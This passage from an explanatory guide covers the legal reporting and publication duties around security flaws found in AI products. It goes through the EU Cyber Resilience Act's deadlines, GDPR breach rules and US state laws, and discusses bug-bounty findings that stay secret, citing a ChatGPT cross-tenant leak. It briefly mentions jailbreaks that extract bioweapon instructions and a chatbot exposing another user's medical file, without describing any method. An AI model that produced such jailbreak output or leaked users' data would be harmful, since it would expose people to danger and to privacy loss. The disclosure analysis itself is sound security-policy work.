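All these publication policies are voluntary. The law requires vendors to report some attacks and data breaches but seldom requires them to explain a flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has exploited.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include most commercial software that people install. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties on 11 December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

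For example, if the maker of a coding tool learned of attacks at noon on 1 March 2027, its early warning would be due by noon on 2 March and its fuller notification by noon on 4 March. If it released a fix on 10 March, the final report would be due by 24 March.

The Act is clearly meant to cover products like Cursor. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it does cover a manufacturer's own servers when an installed product needs them to perform one of its functions. The servers behind a vendor's phone app may therefore be covered, even though the same vendor's website alone would not be. Cloud services also have incident-reporting duties under a separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive.

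The reporting duty depends on malicious use, so a good-faith test like Krut's would not trigger it. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed once a security update is available, including the effect, the severity and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a public account of a flaw, but it is written for updates that users receive, and it is uncertain how far it covers fixes made on a server without telling users.

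Duties under data-protection law depend on what happened to people's information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach to the authority applies to the company that decides how the personal data is used. That company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. If an AI vendor only processes the data for a business customer, it must inform that customer, which must then decide whom to notify. The UK has similar rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches.

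A researcher's access can count as a breach, because the definition includes unauthorised access and does not require bad intent. If a chatbot shows one user another person's real medical file, the vendor may have to report it even if the user immediately deleted the file. The vendor may not have to report a stolen token if nobody used it to open personal data. It has to check its logs to find out which happened, and until then it can't responsibly tell customers they have nothing to worry about.

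Many US state breach laws apply only to listed kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. A leaked conversation about someone's divorce could be private and still not be covered.

### Findings that stay secret

A finding can remain private long after the fix if the vendor never gives permission to publish and the terms set no deadline. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) includes a notice from the period when OpenAI had fixed the flaw and paid the bounty but was still analysing the case. OpenAI had authorised only the statement that Uzonyi "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". If permission had never come, the public would not have learned from that sentence which product was involved or that medical information might have leaked.

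Sometimes the finder is the reason the withheld details stay unpublished. The vendor may take a year to reply, and by then the finder may have changed jobs or deleted the evidence as the rules required. A finder may also agree to stay silent in exchange for a reward.

Permanent secrecy is occasionally justified. Some jailbreaks have no lasting fix, and a description of how one extracts instructions for a biological weapon could remain dangerous for years. There is rarely such a reason to withhold an SSRF flaw once the server is fixed. If the flaw stays secret, customers never learn that they should have replaced their keys, and AI security researchers undercount such flaws because they can count only published ones.

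If a vendor will not approve a full account, the finder can ask to publish only the effect, the affected period, the date of the fix and one sentence about the cause. The vendor can no longer object that attackers would use these facts against its own service, and the facts are enough for customers to check their records and for other developers to check their code.
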